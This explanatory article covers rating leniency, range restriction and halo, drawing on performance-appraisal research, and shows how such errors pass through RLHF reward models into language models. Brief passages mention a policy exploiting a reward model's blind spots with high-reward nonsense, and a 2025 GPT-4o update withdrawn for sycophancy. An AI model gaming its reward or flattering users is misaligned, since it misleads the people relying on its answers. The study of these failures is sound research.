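# Leniency and rating inflation in human evaluations used to train AI systems

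## What are leniency, range restriction and halo, and how do human ratings train an AI system?

Leniency is a rater's tendency to score work higher than its quality warrants. Psychologists have studied it and several related distortions for about a century in performance appraisal, where supervisors and colleagues grade people at work. The same distortions matter for artificial intelligence because developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly on people's opinions of their answers. Workers or users score an answer or pick the better of two, and training then makes the model more likely to write answers that people would rate highly. Some errors in the ratings can therefore become errors in the model's behaviour.

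### How ratings go wrong

Severity, the opposite of leniency, is a tendency to score lower than the quality warrants. In *Rating the Ratings*, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) credit Kneeland with the word "lenient" in 1929 and Ford with "severe" in 1931. They reviewed more than 20 articles from the late 1970s and found that some researchers used "leniency" to mean a rating higher than the person's behaviour warranted, while others meant only that the average rating was above the midpoint of the scale. Comparing the average with the midpoint was by far the most popular way to measure leniency.

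That method works only if average performance lies at the midpoint, and employers select and train people to perform above it. A high average alone therefore doesn't prove leniency, because the work may be good. This caution applies at least as much to AI. If a strong model answers easy questions, a careful rater may consistently give it sixes and sevens, and if each new version writes better answers than the last, the average score should rise.

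Distinguishing leniency from good work requires a standard set independently of the ratings, such as expert consensus or an answer that anyone can check. Accuracy means closeness to that standard. Comparing raters with one another takes less work but reveals less. If half the raters score high and half score low, the overall average may fall at the midpoint and seem normal, but comparing the raters reveals the problem. If every rater adds the same two points, comparing them won't reveal the error because they all agree. Rating inflation means that scores across a whole pool of raters are, or drift, higher than quality warrants.

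McNeal (2019), in *The Effects of Rater Performance and Perspective on Rating Leniency*, adds that treating leniency as a trait of the rater means assuming that the rater is lenient towards different people and on different criteria, and that this tendency is fairly stable. Such leniency and personal taste both contribute to the idiosyncratic rater effect, the part of the variation in scores that is specific to the individual rater.

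Range restriction is the use of only a narrow part of the scale, which shrinks or hides real differences in quality. Kingsbury described it in 1922 as a fear of making distinctions. Textbooks often conflate it with central tendency, the habit of clustering scores around the middle of the scale, but Saal and colleagues distinguish the two because raters can cluster their scores anywhere. A supervisor who gives everyone a 6 out of 7 restricts the range just as much as one who gives everyone a 4. When scores cluster near the top, they run into the ceiling, the highest point of the scale, where answers of different quality receive the same score because raters cannot give a higher one.

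Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression, or one quality that stands out, influences the scores for other qualities. Wells had described the phenomenon in 1907, but the American psychologist Edward Thorndike introduced the term in 1920 after studying officers' ratings of their soldiers. The ratings of quite different traits, such as physique and character, were more strongly correlated than Thorndike thought plausible.

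Correlated scores can also be accurate, since someone who reasons well may also write well. McNeal distinguishes this "true halo" from illusory halo, the extra correlation that comes from the rater. The influence of a rater's overall impression also varies in strength. In its strong form, as Saal and colleagues explain, the impression changes a judgement that the rater had enough information to make separately. In a weaker form, it only fills gaps or affects how the rater interprets ambiguous evidence. Someone who scores the correctness of an answer about tax law without being able to check it would be prone to the weaker form.

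Halo can easily arise in AI training data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how annotators (the people who judge the answers) scored each answer in HelpSteer2, a public dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An annotator would show halo by giving a fluent but mistaken answer a high mark for correctness because it read well.

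### Three raters and four answers

Suppose that four answers to the same question have a true quality of 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a scale of 1 to 7, though in practice nobody knows true quality this exactly. The strict rater takes off one point, the accurate rater reports the true quality, and the lenient rater adds two points.

| Rater | Answer A (quality 3) | Answer B (quality 4) | Answer C (quality 5) | Answer D (quality 6) | Average | Standard deviation |
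|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.12 |
| Accurate | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.12 |
| Lenient | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.25 | 0.83 |

The strict rater's scores are all wrong, but they preserve the gaps between the answers. The lenient rater's scores would too if the scale had no upper limit. Because the scale stops at 7, answer D gets a 7 instead of an 8 and ties with C. The average has risen from 4.5 to 6.25, the range of scores has shrunk from three points to two, and someone who sees only these scores cannot tell that D is better than C.

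Here leniency narrows the range, but the range can also be narrow without leniency. A rater who gave 4, 4, 5 and 5 would have exactly the right average but would not distinguish A from B or C from D.

Studies of ratings mostly report two statistics. The standardised difference, or d, is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average. The accurate rater's average is one point above the strict rater's, and each set of scores has a standard deviation of 1.12, so d is about 0.9.

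Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and a share of variance is the part of the total that comes from one source, such as differences between raters. If we pool the eight scores from the strict and accurate raters, differences between the answers account for 83% of the variance and the difference between the two raters accounts for the other 17%.

### How developers collect judgements

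A language model can write passable answers before anyone rates them, because it has learned from a large body of text and usually from examples of good answers. Developers then use human judgements to train it further, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The simplest judgement is a score for a single answer, for example from 1 to 5. The alternative is a pairwise comparison, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls the choice between the two the largest decision in collecting such data. Developers commonly train on comparisons and keep any scores as background information.

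Annotators who compare two answers often also indicate how much better one is. They may choose among five options, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", or among an even number of options that rules out a tie. Anthropic used an eight-point scale in early work, but reduced each rating to a win for one answer before training on it. Developers can also create comparisons from scores. One method Lambert describes pairs the highest-scoring answer with a randomly chosen answer that scored lower.

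The annotators for Nvidia's dataset scored each of two answers on a five-point scale, from 0 to 4, and then chose among six degrees of preference. Wang and colleagues didn't allow ties because they wanted annotators to make a choice and look harder at small differences. They also suspected that people approach the two tasks with different expectations, since a rater can give both answers a 3 for helpfulness and still prefer one of them.

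Users supply a third kind of judgement when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company added these clicks to the signals that trained an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

Developers still pay people to judge AI answers, even though models have improved. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists "preference selection" among the tasks workers do to help improve the company's models. Developers also use AI judges, which are language models that score or compare answers in place of people. Lambert says it is not publicly known how developers divide the work between people and AI judges for the latest models.

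### How a reward model learns from them

People cannot read every answer that a language model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would have judged each answer. The reward model is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt and an answer.

For comparisons, the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) describes as the most popular choice for reward models. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The model then gives the chance that a person prefers A:

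P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on how far A's reward exceeds B's. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. If the rewards in the example above matched true quality, people would prefer D to C about 73% of the time and D to A about 95% of the time.

Nobody tells the reward model what the rewards are. It starts with poor guesses, and training adjusts them so that the choices people actually made become more probable. The quantity that training makes small, the loss, is for each comparison

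loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen answer well above the other answer and large when it ranks the two in the wrong order. It is 0.31 when the chosen answer is one point ahead and 1.31 when it is one point behind. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 5 and 6 give the same probability as 105 and 106.

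Some developers also use the degree of preference. One variant of the loss, which Wang and colleagues tested, pushes the chosen answer's score further above the rejected answer's score when annotators called the chosen answer "much better" than when they called it "slightly better". Another, which they introduced, instead gives strong preferences more weight, as if those pairs appeared several times in the data.

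Scores call for a different loss. The reward model predicts the score itself, and training makes the squared error small:

loss = (predicted score − score the rater gave)²

This is the squared difference between prediction and rating, so one miss by two points counts as much as four misses by one point. Training averages it over all the rated answers. The level of the scores now matters, because the rater's number is the target. If the reward model predicts 5 for answer C, which is its true quality, the squared error is 0 against the accurate rater's score of 5, 1 against the strict rater's score of 4, and 4 against the lenient rater's score of 7.

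Researchers call this kind of model a regression reward model. Fewer researchers have explored it than the Bradley-Terry kind, but *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* notes that regression models have several times led RewardBench, a public test of how well reward models distinguish better answers from worse ones.

The two losses are related. If a reward model's predicted scores are each within 0.2 points of the target scores, the predicted gap between two answers is off by at most 0.4, and the Bradley-Terry probability calculated from that gap is off by at most 0.1. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves more generally that reducing the squared error on single scores also lowers an upper limit on the error in ordering pairs. However, the usefulness of this guarantee depends on the quality of the target scores. A reward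 model that reproduced the lenient rater's scores perfectly would have no squared error against them, but would still rank C and D as equals.

Clicks can be used in the same way. For characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, Meta trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on annotators' comparisons, and small models that predict the probability of a user reaction such as a thumbs-up. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, relied mainly on the comparisons because they could control the quality and make-up of that data, whereas they found clicks noisy even after heavy filtering. In the end they used the thumbs-up predictions only to help select example answers for further training.

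### How the reward steers the language model

In the last step, the language model that writes the answers, called the policy, learns from the reward model. The policy writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. No person takes part at this stage, so the raters' errors can reach the policy only through the reward model's scores.

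Raising the reward without limit would be a mistake, because the reward model is a reliable guide only to answers that resemble those people judged. Far from these, it may give high rewards to nonsense, and a policy under strong pressure tends to find such cases. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for distance from the starting point:

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

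KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the starting model. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement, so the policy barely changes when β is high and can change a great deal to increase its reward when β is low. Nie and colleagues compare this trade-off to choosing a step size on a mountain of unknown shape. The steps have to be large enough to make progress but small enough that the climber does not trust a bad map for too long.

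Developers often repeat this loop many times. Meta produced 15 versions of its chat model between January 2024 and September 2025, and collected fresh conversations and annotations from new versions as it went. Lambert explains that developers repeat the loop because judgements help most when they concern answers from the current family of models, since each model has its own writing habits. Annotators therefore keep rating new answers that should be better than the old ones, and by the tenth version there may be little room left at the top of the scale.

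## How large are these distortions when people rate people at work?

When one person rates a colleague, about half of the variance in the scores typically comes from the rater, and some estimates exceed 60%. The most detailed evidence comes from multisource or "360-degree" ratings, in which a manager's bosses, peers and subordinates all fill in the same questionnaire, usually to help the manager improve. Because each manager has several raters and each questionnaire covers several qualities, researchers can estimate how much of the variance comes from the managers, the raters and other sources.

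Comparing raters with each other cannot reveal an error they all share. These studies can therefore show how much raters differ in leniency and taste, but not how inflated the ratings are overall.

### Splitting the scores into their sources

Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010), in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, analysed ratings of 22,420 managers on a five-point scale. They found that one rater's scores for different qualities were much more closely related than different raters' scores for the same quality. When one rater scored a manager on two qualities, such as leadership and technical skill, the average raw correlation was 0.81. When two raters scored the same manager on the same quality, it was only 0.21, not much above the 0.15 for two raters scoring different qualities.

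Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, had earlier used such correlations to divide the variance in ratings into five parts. They used two datasets, with 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Seven people rated each manager: two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and the manager. If all the raters think highly of a manager on every quality, that counts as the manager's general performance, and if they agree about one quality in particular, that counts as performance on that quality. An opinion that only the bosses share counts as an effect of their role. If only one rater scores a manager highly on everything, that counts as an effect of the individual rater. The remainder is random error.

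Scullen and colleagues attributed 62% of the variance in ratings to individual raters in their first dataset and 53% in their second. They attributed 21% and 25% to the managers' performance, general and specific together. Hoffman and colleagues later attributed a similar 55% to individual raters, or about 58% with self-ratings counted in both of their samples. But they attributed 22% to the rater's role, more than twice as much as Scullen and colleagues had.

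In *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues (2020) estimated all of these effects at once, along with the effects of the separate questions on the form. Their two samples were 392 managers at a British manufacturer, with 1,495 raters, and 342 managers from several industries, with 2,636 raters. They found that the role mattered a great deal and the individual rater fairly little. But the individual rater dominated again when they reanalysed the supervisors' ratings on their own in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability in Supervisor Ratings*.

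The table gives each source's share as a percentage. "Profile" means differences between one manager's qualities, such as being better at teamwork than at getting results.

| Analysis | Manager's general performance | Manager's profile | Rater's role | Individual rater | Error and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scullen and colleagues, first dataset | 13 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 11 |
| Scullen and colleagues, second dataset | 14 | 11 | 7 | 53 | 18 |
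| Hoffman and colleagues, average of two samples | 4 | 7 | 22 | 55 | 15 |
| Jackson and colleagues, manufacturer, all roles | 27 | 1 | 53 | 17 | 2 |
| Jackson and colleagues, several industries, all roles | 38 | 13 | 31 | 6 | 12 |
| Jackson and colleagues, manufacturer, supervisors only | 29 | about 1 | – | 70 | about 1 |

Some rows add up to slightly more than 100, and the figures for the individual rater in the last three rows include random error.

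About half of the 53% of variance attributed to role at the manufacturer arose because some roles gave everybody higher scores than other roles did, which is leniency by a whole group. The other half arose because the roles disagreed about particular managers. When Jackson and colleagues averaged the raters within each role, individual quirks partly cancelled out, and the rater's share fell to 9% at the manufacturer and 4% in the other sample. Averaging barely increased the share explained by the manager's profile, which was still only 1.3% at the manufacturer. In the other sample, 24 specific qualities explained 2.9%, and the five broad groups they belonged to explained another 10%.

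### Why the estimates differ

Estimates differ partly because researchers can attribute variance only to the sources their model includes. In 1998 Mount and colleagues attributed about 72% of the variance to individual raters, using a model with no separate term for the rater's role. Hoffman and colleagues reanalysed the same ratings with a model that included both, and attributed 49% to the rater and 25% to the role. Kraiger and Teachout left individual raters out of their 1990 analysis and attributed about 34% to the role, but Jackson and colleagues point out that some of this may have belonged to the raters.

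The statistical methods differ too. Scullen and colleagues inferred the effects of raters and roles from the correlations that remained after the model accounted for the managers' performance. Hoffman and colleagues argue that this method attributes role variance to performance, particularly when role effects are strong and overlap. Jackson and colleagues criticise Hoffman's approach. Hoffman and colleagues picked two raters at random from each role and labelled them 1 and 2. "Boss 1" was usually a different person for each manager, and another random draw might have given different results.

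The jump from 17% to 70% at the manufacturer is harder to explain. Jackson and colleagues attribute it to removing the role effects, which had made the rater effects look small by comparison. That can only be part of the explanation. When the data contain only supervisors' ratings, any view of a manager that the supervisors have in common should raise the manager's share. Taken at face value, the 2020 figures imply a correlation of about 0.77 between the scores that two raters in the same role give a manager. In Hoffman's data, the correlation between two bosses scoring a manager on the same quality was only 0.28 to 0.36. The 2020 study therefore probably understates how much of a single person's rating reflects the rater, and half or more is the safer estimate.

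The supervisors-only analysis also separates leniency from the rest of the variance due to raters. At the manufacturer, a supervisor's general tendency to score high or low explained 17% to 22% of the variance in scores, depending on how the researchers averaged them. Supervisors' differing opinions of particular managers explained 26% to 34%. A 2015 study by O'Neill and colleagues found 23% for the general tendency and 25% for the differing opinions.

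If leniency explains a fifth of the variance in scores, its standard deviation is √0.2, or about 0.45, times that of the scores. A supervisor one standard deviation more lenient than average would then raise the score of everyone they rate by about 0.45 standard deviations. This figure is rough because each supervisor at the manufacturer rated only about three managers, which makes it hard to tell a generous supervisor from one with a strong team.

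### How well supervisors agree

A simpler way to gauge the rater's influence is to correlate two supervisors' ratings of the same employees. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, pooled 40 studies and found an average correlation of 0.52 for overall job performance. If the two supervisors' errors are independent, about 52% of the variance in one supervisor's ratings is common to both and 48% is not. Psychologists have since used 0.52 as the standard estimate of how reliable a supervisor's rating is.

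Across 224 independent samples, agreement between supervisors on overall performance averages 0.61 when they give the ratings purely for research, but 0.45 when the ratings are used in decisions such as promotion. Supervisors also agree less about particular aspects of performance than about performance overall.

More raters help. If r is the correlation between two raters, the reliability of an average of k raters is

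reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.52, an average of two supervisors has a reliability of 0.68 and an average of four has 0.81. But the formula counts everything the ratings have in common as performance. If the same confident manner impresses all four supervisors, their average will be consistent but too high.

*Explaining the Weak Relationship Between Job Performance and Ratings of Job Performance* (Murphy, 2008) compares three accounts of how ratings go wrong. In the first, a rating is performance plus random error, so averaging across raters is the right fix. In the second, scores also depend on influences such as the rating form, the type of job and the rater's memory, and averaging won't remove the influences that raters share. In the third, raters have their own goals, so they may know what score a person deserves and give a different one.

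### Halo and the general factor

People who score well on one aspect of a job tend to score well on the others. Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, report that across more than 300 studies the different aspects shared over half of their variance. Psychologists call what they share the general factor in job performance. Halo would produce a general factor even if the aspects were unrelated, but there is also good reason to expect a real one, because traits such as intelligence and conscientiousness help with almost every part of a job.

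Comparing raters can help to separate the two explanations. A supervisor's overall impression of a worker may link that supervisor's own scores for effort and quality of work, but it can't influence another supervisor's scores. So if one supervisor's effort scores correlate with another's quality scores, the correlation can't come from either supervisor's private halo.

Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, used 90 years of studies to estimate that halo inflated the correlations between aspects of performance by 33% when supervisors gave the ratings and by 63% when peers did. A true correlation of 0.50 would therefore appear as about 0.67 in supervisors' ratings and about 0.82 in peers' ratings. After the researchers removed halo and three other kinds of error, a general factor still accounted for 60% of the variance. These results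 suggest that halo is large, but that most of the overlap between scores is real.

Hoffman and colleagues disagree about the second part. Their general factor explained only 3.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 27% in the 2005 analysis before it was corrected for error. They point out that Viswesvaran and colleagues assumed that roles have no effect, so views specific to a role may have been counted as general performance.

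The two sides disagree less than it seems from these numbers. Hoffman and colleagues added up all the variance that different raters share, whether it was labelled general performance, performance on one quality or the view from a role. The total was 27% for Viswesvaran and colleagues, 31% for Scullen and colleagues and 32% for Hoffman and colleagues' own study. So roughly 30% of the variance in one person's rating reflects something that at least some other raters also see, and the two sides mostly disagree about what to call it.

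The very small share for a manager's profile is ambiguous in the same way. Jackson and colleagues quote Thorndike's 1920 complaint that raters were "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities", and advise employers not to base promotions on scores for separate qualities. But raters would also give flat profiles if good managers really were good at most things, or if busy supervisors ticked the same box all the way down the form. Knowing how strongly the qualities are really correlated would not show how much halo error there is, because *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error* (Solomonson and Lance, 1997) found that the two were unrelated.

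### Bias or a different viewpoint?

Appraisal researchers have long disputed whether the rater's share of the variance is error, though both sides accept that raters differ. Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones argued in 2000 that it is error, because it consists of leniency, halo, passing moods and random slips. Viswesvaran and Ones add that any science needs observers who agree. If good performance were whatever each supervisor thought it was, employers would have no basis for choosing a hiring test, evaluating a training course or awarding merit pay.

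Schmidt and colleagues were responding to Murphy and DeShon, who argue in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings* (2000) that rater effects are systematic and should not be treated as random noise. One supervisor may know an employee from meetings with clients and another from organising deliveries. If the employee is charming with clients and careless with deliveries, the supervisors will disagree and both will be right. Murphy and DeShon recount in *Progress in psychometrics* that Schmidt and colleagues called this position radical. Schmidt and colleagues insisted that the reliability of ratings is a separate question from whether they measure the right thing.

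The case that rating differences reflect legitimate viewpoints is strongest when raters hold different roles. Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008), in *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space*, argue that bosses, peers and subordinates hold different and perhaps equally valid views of the same manager. In Hoffman's data, after allowing for measurement error, the shared views of bosses and of peers correlated at 0.86 on average, those of peers and subordinates at 0.69, and those of bosses and subordinates at 0.55. Agreement falls with distance in the hierarchy, as we would expect if people at each level see a different side of the manager's work. But this pattern could also arise because people at neighbouring levels share interests and prejudices.

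There is less evidence about individual raters. In their reanalysis, Jackson and colleagues used an estimate from assessment centres, where trained assessors watch candidates carry out several exercises. Between 34% and 38% of the variance there came from assessors noticing that candidates did better in some exercises than in others. If a similar share of the systematic rater variance in supervisors' ratings were legitimate, the reliability of overall scores would rise from 0.50 to as much as 0.69 at the manufacturer, and from 0.49 to 0.66 in the other sample. These are projections from a different setting. Jackson and colleagues suggest measuring the share directly by having the same raters observe the same people in several work contexts.

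In occupations such as healthcare, studies often have two raters watch the same person at the same time. Burke and colleagues provisionally put agreement in such studies at around 0.80, which suggests that much of the usual disagreement arises because supervisors have seen different behaviour. Two annotators judging the same AI answer read the same text, so their disagreement should be harder to defend on these grounds, though they can still differ in what they know and value.

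### Do rater errors make ratings inaccurate?

Researchers long treated leniency, halo and range restriction as signs that ratings were inaccurate. Murphy and Balzer (1989) tested this assumption in *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* by combining 10 studies (total sample 1,096) that had measured both the errors and the accuracy of the ratings. The average correlation between error and accuracy was 0.05, so one explained about 0.25% of the variance in the other. Even at the 90th percentile, after statistical corrections, the correlation was only 0.11. Murphy and Balzer found no conditions under which the relationship was stronger, and recommended against using error measures to judge accuracy.

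Measuring the accuracy of ratings requires an independent standard. Borman (1977), in *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, videotaped people performing two jobs and asked 14 experts to rate the performances carefully. The experts agreed almost perfectly, with a typical correlation of 0.97, so Borman treated their average ratings as "true scores" and compared 146 students' ratings with those scores.

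Accuracy also has several parts, and the psychologist Lee Cronbach distinguished four of them in 1955. A rater may get the overall level of the scores right, the order of the people, the average standing of each quality across the group, or each person's particular strengths and weaknesses. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. Suppose that four employees deserve a 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale:

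| Rater | Employee A (deserves 3) | Employee B (deserves 4) | Employee C (deserves 5) | Employee D (deserves 6) | Average | Standard deviation | Average miss | Correlation with deserved scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5.5 | 1.12 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Tidy | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4.5 | 1.12 | 1.5 | 0.00 |

The tidy rater's scores have exactly the right average and spread, so the usual checks would find neither leniency nor range restriction, but the scores contain no information about who is better. The lenient rater's scores would fail a check for leniency, but they rank all four employees correctly and are, on average, closer to the deserved scores than the tidy rater's are.

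Halo can be similarly harmless for some purposes. A rater who gives an employee the same score for every quality misses that employee's strengths and weaknesses, but may still rank employees correctly if the overall impression is accurate. If the qualities tend to go together, that impression may also be more accurate than a guess for qualities the rater has hardly observed.

The ratings by Borman's students also cast doubt on whether leniency is a fixed trait of the rater. The students' halo and range restriction were reasonably consistent across the two jobs, but their leniency wasn't. A student who rated the performers in one job generously might rate those in the other strictly.

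Murphy and Balzer's result comes from only ten studies, and a correlation near zero among ordinary raters doesn't make extreme leniency harmless. If a supervisor gives everyone 7 out of 7, the ratings don't show who performs better. But the result does undermine the practice of judging raters by the distribution of their scores. An employer who drops the raters with the highest averages may lose some of those who are best at telling strong employees from weak ones.

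## Why do raters inflate, and do the same reasons apply to rating an AI's answers?

People give higher scores when the scores affect the person they are rating, largely because they don't want to harm that person or spoil a relationship. Neither reason easily applies to an AI's answers. Other causes might apply, such as doubt about how good an answer is or worry about what a reviewer will think, but the evidence for these comes from workplaces.

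### Ratings that have consequences

In 1951 Taylor and Wherry predicted that supervisors would be more lenient when ratings were "for keeps". Later studies were about evenly split between supporting and contradicting this prediction. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined 22 of them, with a total sample of 57,775. Each study compared ratings used for decisions such as pay or promotion with ratings used for research or to help the employee improve.

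Ratings used for decisions averaged 0.32 standard deviations higher than ratings given for research, after a correction for the unreliability of ratings. The uncorrected gap was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.38. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, raters add about a quarter of a point when the rating will be used for a decision. Their total leniency may be larger, since they may also inflate ratings for research.

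Three studies supplied 92% of the sample, and one study of naval appraisals supplied more than half. Jawahar and Williams therefore gave every study equal weight. Weighting by size would have raised the uncorrected gap from 0.25 to 0.40, or to 0.31 without the naval study. The effect also varied widely between settings. Jawahar and Williams expected 95% of true effects to fall between −0.46 and 1.11, so in some workplaces the gap may be absent or reversed.

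| Condition | Number of studies | Corrected gap (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Real workplaces and classrooms | 16 | 0.41 |
| Laboratory | 6 | 0.09 |
| Raters from organisations | 8 | 0.50 |
| Student raters | 14 | 0.22 |
| Bosses rating subordinates | 11 | 0.40 |
| Subordinates or students rating those above them | 8 | 0.09 |
| Raters watched the person live | 16 | 0.41 |
| Raters read a written description | 4 | 0.15 |
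| Raters watched a videotape | 2 | −0.04 |
| Ordinary graphic scale | 19 | 0.34 |
| Forced choice between descriptions | 3 | 0.18 |
| Behavioural anchors | 2 | 0.03 |

The gap was largest when managers rated their own subordinates in real organisations. The comparisons overlap, so it is hard to tell which part of that situation matters most. There are as many field studies as live-observation studies, with the same total sample, so they are evidently the same 16 studies. In several of the studies with student raters, students rated their teachers, so those ratings were also upward ratings. The differences between rating formats were not statistically significant, and the figures come from only three studies for forced choice and two for behavioural anchors.

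Someone who scores an AI's answer is most like the raters who read a written description. Those raters showed a gap of 0.15, which was not reliably different from zero, but four studies are too few to establish whether a gap exists. An earlier meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues had only two such studies and found a gap of about 1.7.

### Inflating on purpose

Jawahar and Williams cite Longenecker, Sims and Gioia, who described in 1987 how managers deliberately inflate ratings to reward subordinates they like, encourage loyalty or advance their own agendas. Other managers inflate them to avoid an unpleasant conversation, protect someone's pay rise or encourage a weak performer. Managers also deflate ratings to punish rebellious subordinates who otherwise perform well.

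Cheng, Hui and Cascio (2017), in *Leniency Bias in Performance Ratings*, list eight explanations for leniency that psychologists had proposed more than half a century earlier. Some concern the manager's own standing. A poor rating may reflect badly on the manager, who also gains a reputation for influence when subordinates win promotions. Another explanation is that raters may assume the organisation has already dismissed anyone who deserved a low score.

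Personality also seems to affect leniency. Cheng and colleagues asked staff at a Hong Kong estate agency to rate colleagues they knew, and found that extroverted and agreeable people rated more generously. The organisers had promised that the ratings would be anonymous and would not affect pay, so their generosity did not depend on formal consequences. However, the study had only 72 usable participants, and its measure of agreeableness was unreliable.

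McNeal tested whether employees who perform well rate others more strictly. In data from a multinational healthcare organisation, they did not, and raters who thought highly of their own performance were slightly more lenient.

### Inflating while trying to be accurate

Raters can also inflate scores without wanting to mislead anyone. In the model that Golman and Bhatia (2012), in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, propose, a manager wants to give the right score but isn't sure what it is, and feels worse about underrating someone than about overrating them. The manager's cost is

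cost = λ × (true quality − score), if the score is too low

cost = score − true quality, if the score is too high

where λ says how many times worse it is to underrate by a point than to overrate by a point. Raising the score a little saves λ if the true quality is higher and costs 1 if it is lower. The manager does best to keep raising it until the two balance:

λ × (chance that quality is above the score) = chance that quality is below the score

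At the best score, the chance that quality is below the score is λ / (λ + 1). The best score is the median of what the manager believes about quality when λ is 1, and higher when λ is greater than 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rater's belief about an answer follows a normal curve with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the penalty per point is twice as large for underrating as for overrating. The score with the lowest expected penalty has two thirds of the curve below it, which puts it 0.43 standard deviations above the mean, at about 4.43. Reporting that score instead of 4 lowers the rater's expected penalty from 1.20 to 1.09.

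| Cost of underrating compared with overrating | Best score if the standard deviation is 0.5 | Best score if the standard deviation is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 3.78 | 3.57 |
| The same | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Twice as much | 4.22 | 4.43 |
| Six times as much | 4.53 | 5.07 |

In this model inflation needs both doubt and unequal costs. A rater who knows the true quality reports it, whatever λ is.

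Uncertainty also compresses the ratings. In an example from Golman and Bhatia, a manager named Alice rates employees whose competence averages 50, with a standard deviation of 8. She measures their performance with an error that has a standard deviation of 6. Barry appears to be at 60 and Bob at 40. Since 36% of the variance in her measurements is noise, she should move both estimates towards the average, to 56.4 and 43.6. If she considers underrating six times worse than overrating, she then adds 5.1 to each and reports 61.5 and 48.7. The gap between the two employees falls from 20 points to 12.8, and on average the least competent employees get the most inflated ratings.

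Golman and Bhatia cite earlier research that found more leniency when managers had little information about performance and when they had a close relationship with the employee. Their model fits both findings, but it came after them, so they are not an independent test. The model also implies that clear criteria and better information should help managers who are trying to be accurate, though these will do little for managers who deliberately give a 5 to an employee they know deserves a 3.

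### How inflation builds up over time

Almost 95% of Airbnb hosts average between 4.5 and 5 stars, according to a study cited in *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024), but that may be because most hosts are good. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) offers better evidence of inflation because it follows scores over time and compares them with other signs of satisfaction.

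In one online labour market, employers hire people for remote work such as programming and rate them from 1 to 5 stars when the job ends. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85%. Average ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces studied.

To find out whether employers had simply become more satisfied, Filippas and colleagues trained a model to predict star ratings from early written comments, then applied it to later ones. The predicted ratings rose much less than the actual ratings, which implies that inflation caused more than half of the increase over six years. Employers who called a worker's performance "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. If employers had also begun writing kinder comments, the true share of inflation would be even higher.

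The platform also experimented with private feedback, which it promised not to show to workers or other employers. Over about ten months, the private scores fell while the public ratings for the same jobs rose slightly. Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave four or more stars in public. Hardly any employers rated a worker well in private but badly in public.

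The platform then started publishing each worker's average private score. The scores began to rise immediately, although the tone of the written comments changed little. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers didn't want to harm the workers' prospects. Fear of retaliation can't easily explain the rise, because the platform released the scores in batches, so workers generally couldn't tell which employer had given which score.

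This reluctance can reinforce itself. A four-star rating does little harm when many workers have three or four stars, but it stands out once most have five. An employer who wants to spare the worker then has to give a five, which raises the average again. Cheng and colleagues mention a similar pressure among Uber passengers, who reported giving higher ratings because drivers risked removal if their average fell below 4.6.

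*Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) favours a related explanation, that norms have shifted and people now give the top score to an average experience. People who have learned that five stars means "nothing went wrong" may rate anything that way, including an AI's answers. Kindness is less clearly a reason to inflate an AI's ratings, because it requires someone to be kind to.

Filippas and colleagues expect inflation to be strongest when people rate other people. Ratings of products on Amazon and restaurants on Yelp are more spread out, and Filippas and colleagues cite research in which the average Amazon review became more negative over time. An AI's answer is more like a product than a freelancer in this respect.

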